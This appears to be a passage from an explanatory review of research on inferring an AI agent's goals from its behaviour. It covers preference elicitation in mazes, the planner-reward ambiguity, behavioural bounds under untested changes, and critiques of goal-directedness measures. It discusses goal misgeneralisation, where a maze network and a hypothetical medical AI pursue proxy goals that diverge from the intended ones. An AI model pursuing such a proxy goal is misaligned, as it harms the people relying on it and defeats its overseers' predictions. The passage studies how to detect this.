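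One example is an agent that always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y a little and pass through it when doing so adds no steps. We can distinguish these explanations by adding walls. If the agent settles for y when x is 11 steps away and y is 4, we also learn something about how much it values each.

A tester who can make any action lead anywhere needs few environments to work out the agent's goal. The tester first lets the agent choose between squares in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. With 16 squares, four environments find the agent's favourite and four more find its least favourite. The agent then chooses between each remaining square and a gamble between those two. If it is indifferent between a square and a gamble with a 30% chance of the favourite, that square is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four more environments,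 each halving the range of possible values, would place every square's value to within about 0.03, for a total of 12. For 1,000 squares, the same method needs about 24.

Most testers can't do this. Amin and Singh also simulated a tester who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where the best square was worth 10. Even with the best of 1,300 ways of choosing and analysing a single maze, the least accurate estimate of a square's value was off by more than 5 on average.

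The method assumes that the agent acts optimally for the same reward in every environment, and that the tester knows all the states that might matter to the agent. Arghal and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. The maze network probably doesn't meet them either, since an optimal agent would have no reason to respond to straight-line distance through walls.

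### When we don't know how well it plans

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the agent is rational. They explain behaviour by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes any biases. Every reward is then compatible with every behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. A mouse that goes right may like cheese and choose well, hate cheese and always choose the worst option, or want nothing and have a planner that makes it go right whatever the reward.

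Testing the mouse in more environments doesn't solve this problem. When we move the cheese or reverse the ice, the mouse that hates cheese and plans backwards still does what a rational cheese-lover would do.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible mouse. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The backwards mouse needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the sensible one. The mouse that wants nothing is close to the simplest possible, because any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and a planner that just stores the behaviour contains hardly anything else.

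The proof assumes that we know the agent's behaviour in every situation and that our programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange explanations are simple, but only conjecture that the explanation people would accept is much more complex. They argue that describing human biases takes a lot of detail, and that people disagree with each other and even with themselves about what is rational.

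Less extreme versions of the backwards mouse problem are common. Hershberger's chicks, for example, kept chasing a receding food cup. They may have wanted the food and been bad at getting it, or they may have wanted to chase the cup and been very good at it. They ate when the cup stood still, but that doesn't rule out the second explanation, because an animal might enjoy both eating and chasing. We prefer the first explanation because we assume that hungry animals want food more than they want to chase things.

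Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative and argue that observation alone can't provide it. They infer that people must share many such assumptions, since we often agree about what other people want. Their result concerns behaviour, so it doesn't rule out learning more from how an agent came about or what is inside it. For example, we know what reward the maze network trained on. But someone would still have to decide which of its internal parts counted as a goal and which as a mistake in planning.

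### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

A tester who can't identify a goal may still be able to predict what the agent will do. Bellot and colleagues derived bounds on an agent's behaviour after an untested change. They assumed that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where we have watched it, that it chooses the action with the highest expected utility, and that we can observe that utility.

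Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of the patients it has seen, 40% had blood pressure at a good level. All of these patients do well on A, and half do well on B. Suppose the AI has to treat people who all take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at this level. Which treatment will it choose?

For the 40% who would have had good blood pressure anyway, nothing changes, and treatment A has an advantage of

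0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2

Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once their blood pressure is good. The AI's beliefs about them may range from all doing well only on B to all doing well only on A, which adds between −0.6 and 0.6. Its total preference for A therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and we can't rule out either treatment. If 80% of the original patients had had good blood pressure, with the same success rates, the range would be 0.2 to 0.6, and we could be sure the AI would choose A.

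Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and nobody knows how, we can't rule out any action, however much of its past behaviour we have seen.

Goal misgeneralisation breaks the third assumption. Suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health, which is present in at least 90% of the cases where a patient really does well. The lower limit of its preference for A then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If we know nothing about how its goal relates to the patients' health, the limit falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and we can learn nothing from past behaviour. Anyone who had assumed that the maze network had cheese as its goal would have made confident predictions about what it would do when the cheese was moved, many of them wrong.

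### Is there a definite goal to find?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a model fits a system, not a property the system has by itself. They use the mouse in much of their argument, and they mainly criticize the score that MacDermott and colleagues proposed.

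In one example, there is no cheese in the maze, so a mouse looking for cheese can't do better than one wandering at random. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues' score for goal-directedness is zero when a mouse can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest score available, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. This is a fair point about watching a mouse in one world, but a tester can add cheese to the maze or make one route lead away from the black hole.

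Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to stop its hunger. It may want to eat it now or keep it for later. Scheffler had raised a similar difficulty in 1959. When two descriptions predict different behaviour, we can give the mouse a choice that shows which is right, as we did with the cheese and the cloth. But we can always think of a more detailed description, so the tests never end. In practice, we can stop when the remaining descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation we care about. For example, someone who wants to keep mice out of a kitchen doesn't need to know whether they prefer cheddar to other cheeses.

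Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other walk away from it, the first has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other reasons, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Kenton and colleagues' method allows for several agents but doesn't remove this difficulty. Testing each mouse alone would be much easier, though it might not show how they behave together.

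Looking inside a system has its own problems, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They acknowledge that a different classifier might have succeeded, but think the underlying reason is that networks don't store goals directly. Mini and colleagues' results suggest that this view is too pessimistic for a single network. They examined activations rather than weights, and checked their findings by changing the activations and watching how the mouse behaved. This method can work on one network even if other networks pursue the same goal differently.

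Another objection is that a goal may not be entirely inside the system. A mouse may be searching for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. For the network that chose the yellow gem, seeking the line and seeking something yellow were the same in practice as long as every yellow thing in the maze was also the right shape. After the change they differed, and the network mostly went for the colour.

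Rajcic and Søgaard mention research on real mice, whose brains seem to track progress through a task without needing to represent the goal explicitly. If so, a search for a stored goal might fail even in a very capable mouse, though the adaptation test would still work.

They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. But they would prefer researchers to observe AI systems in realistic simulations, which don't require anyone to define a goal first. They acknowledge that the way people use AI systems keeps changing, so a simulation that is realistic today may not resemble the situations that systems face later. A tester who relies on simulations therefore still has to predict what a system will do in untested conditions.
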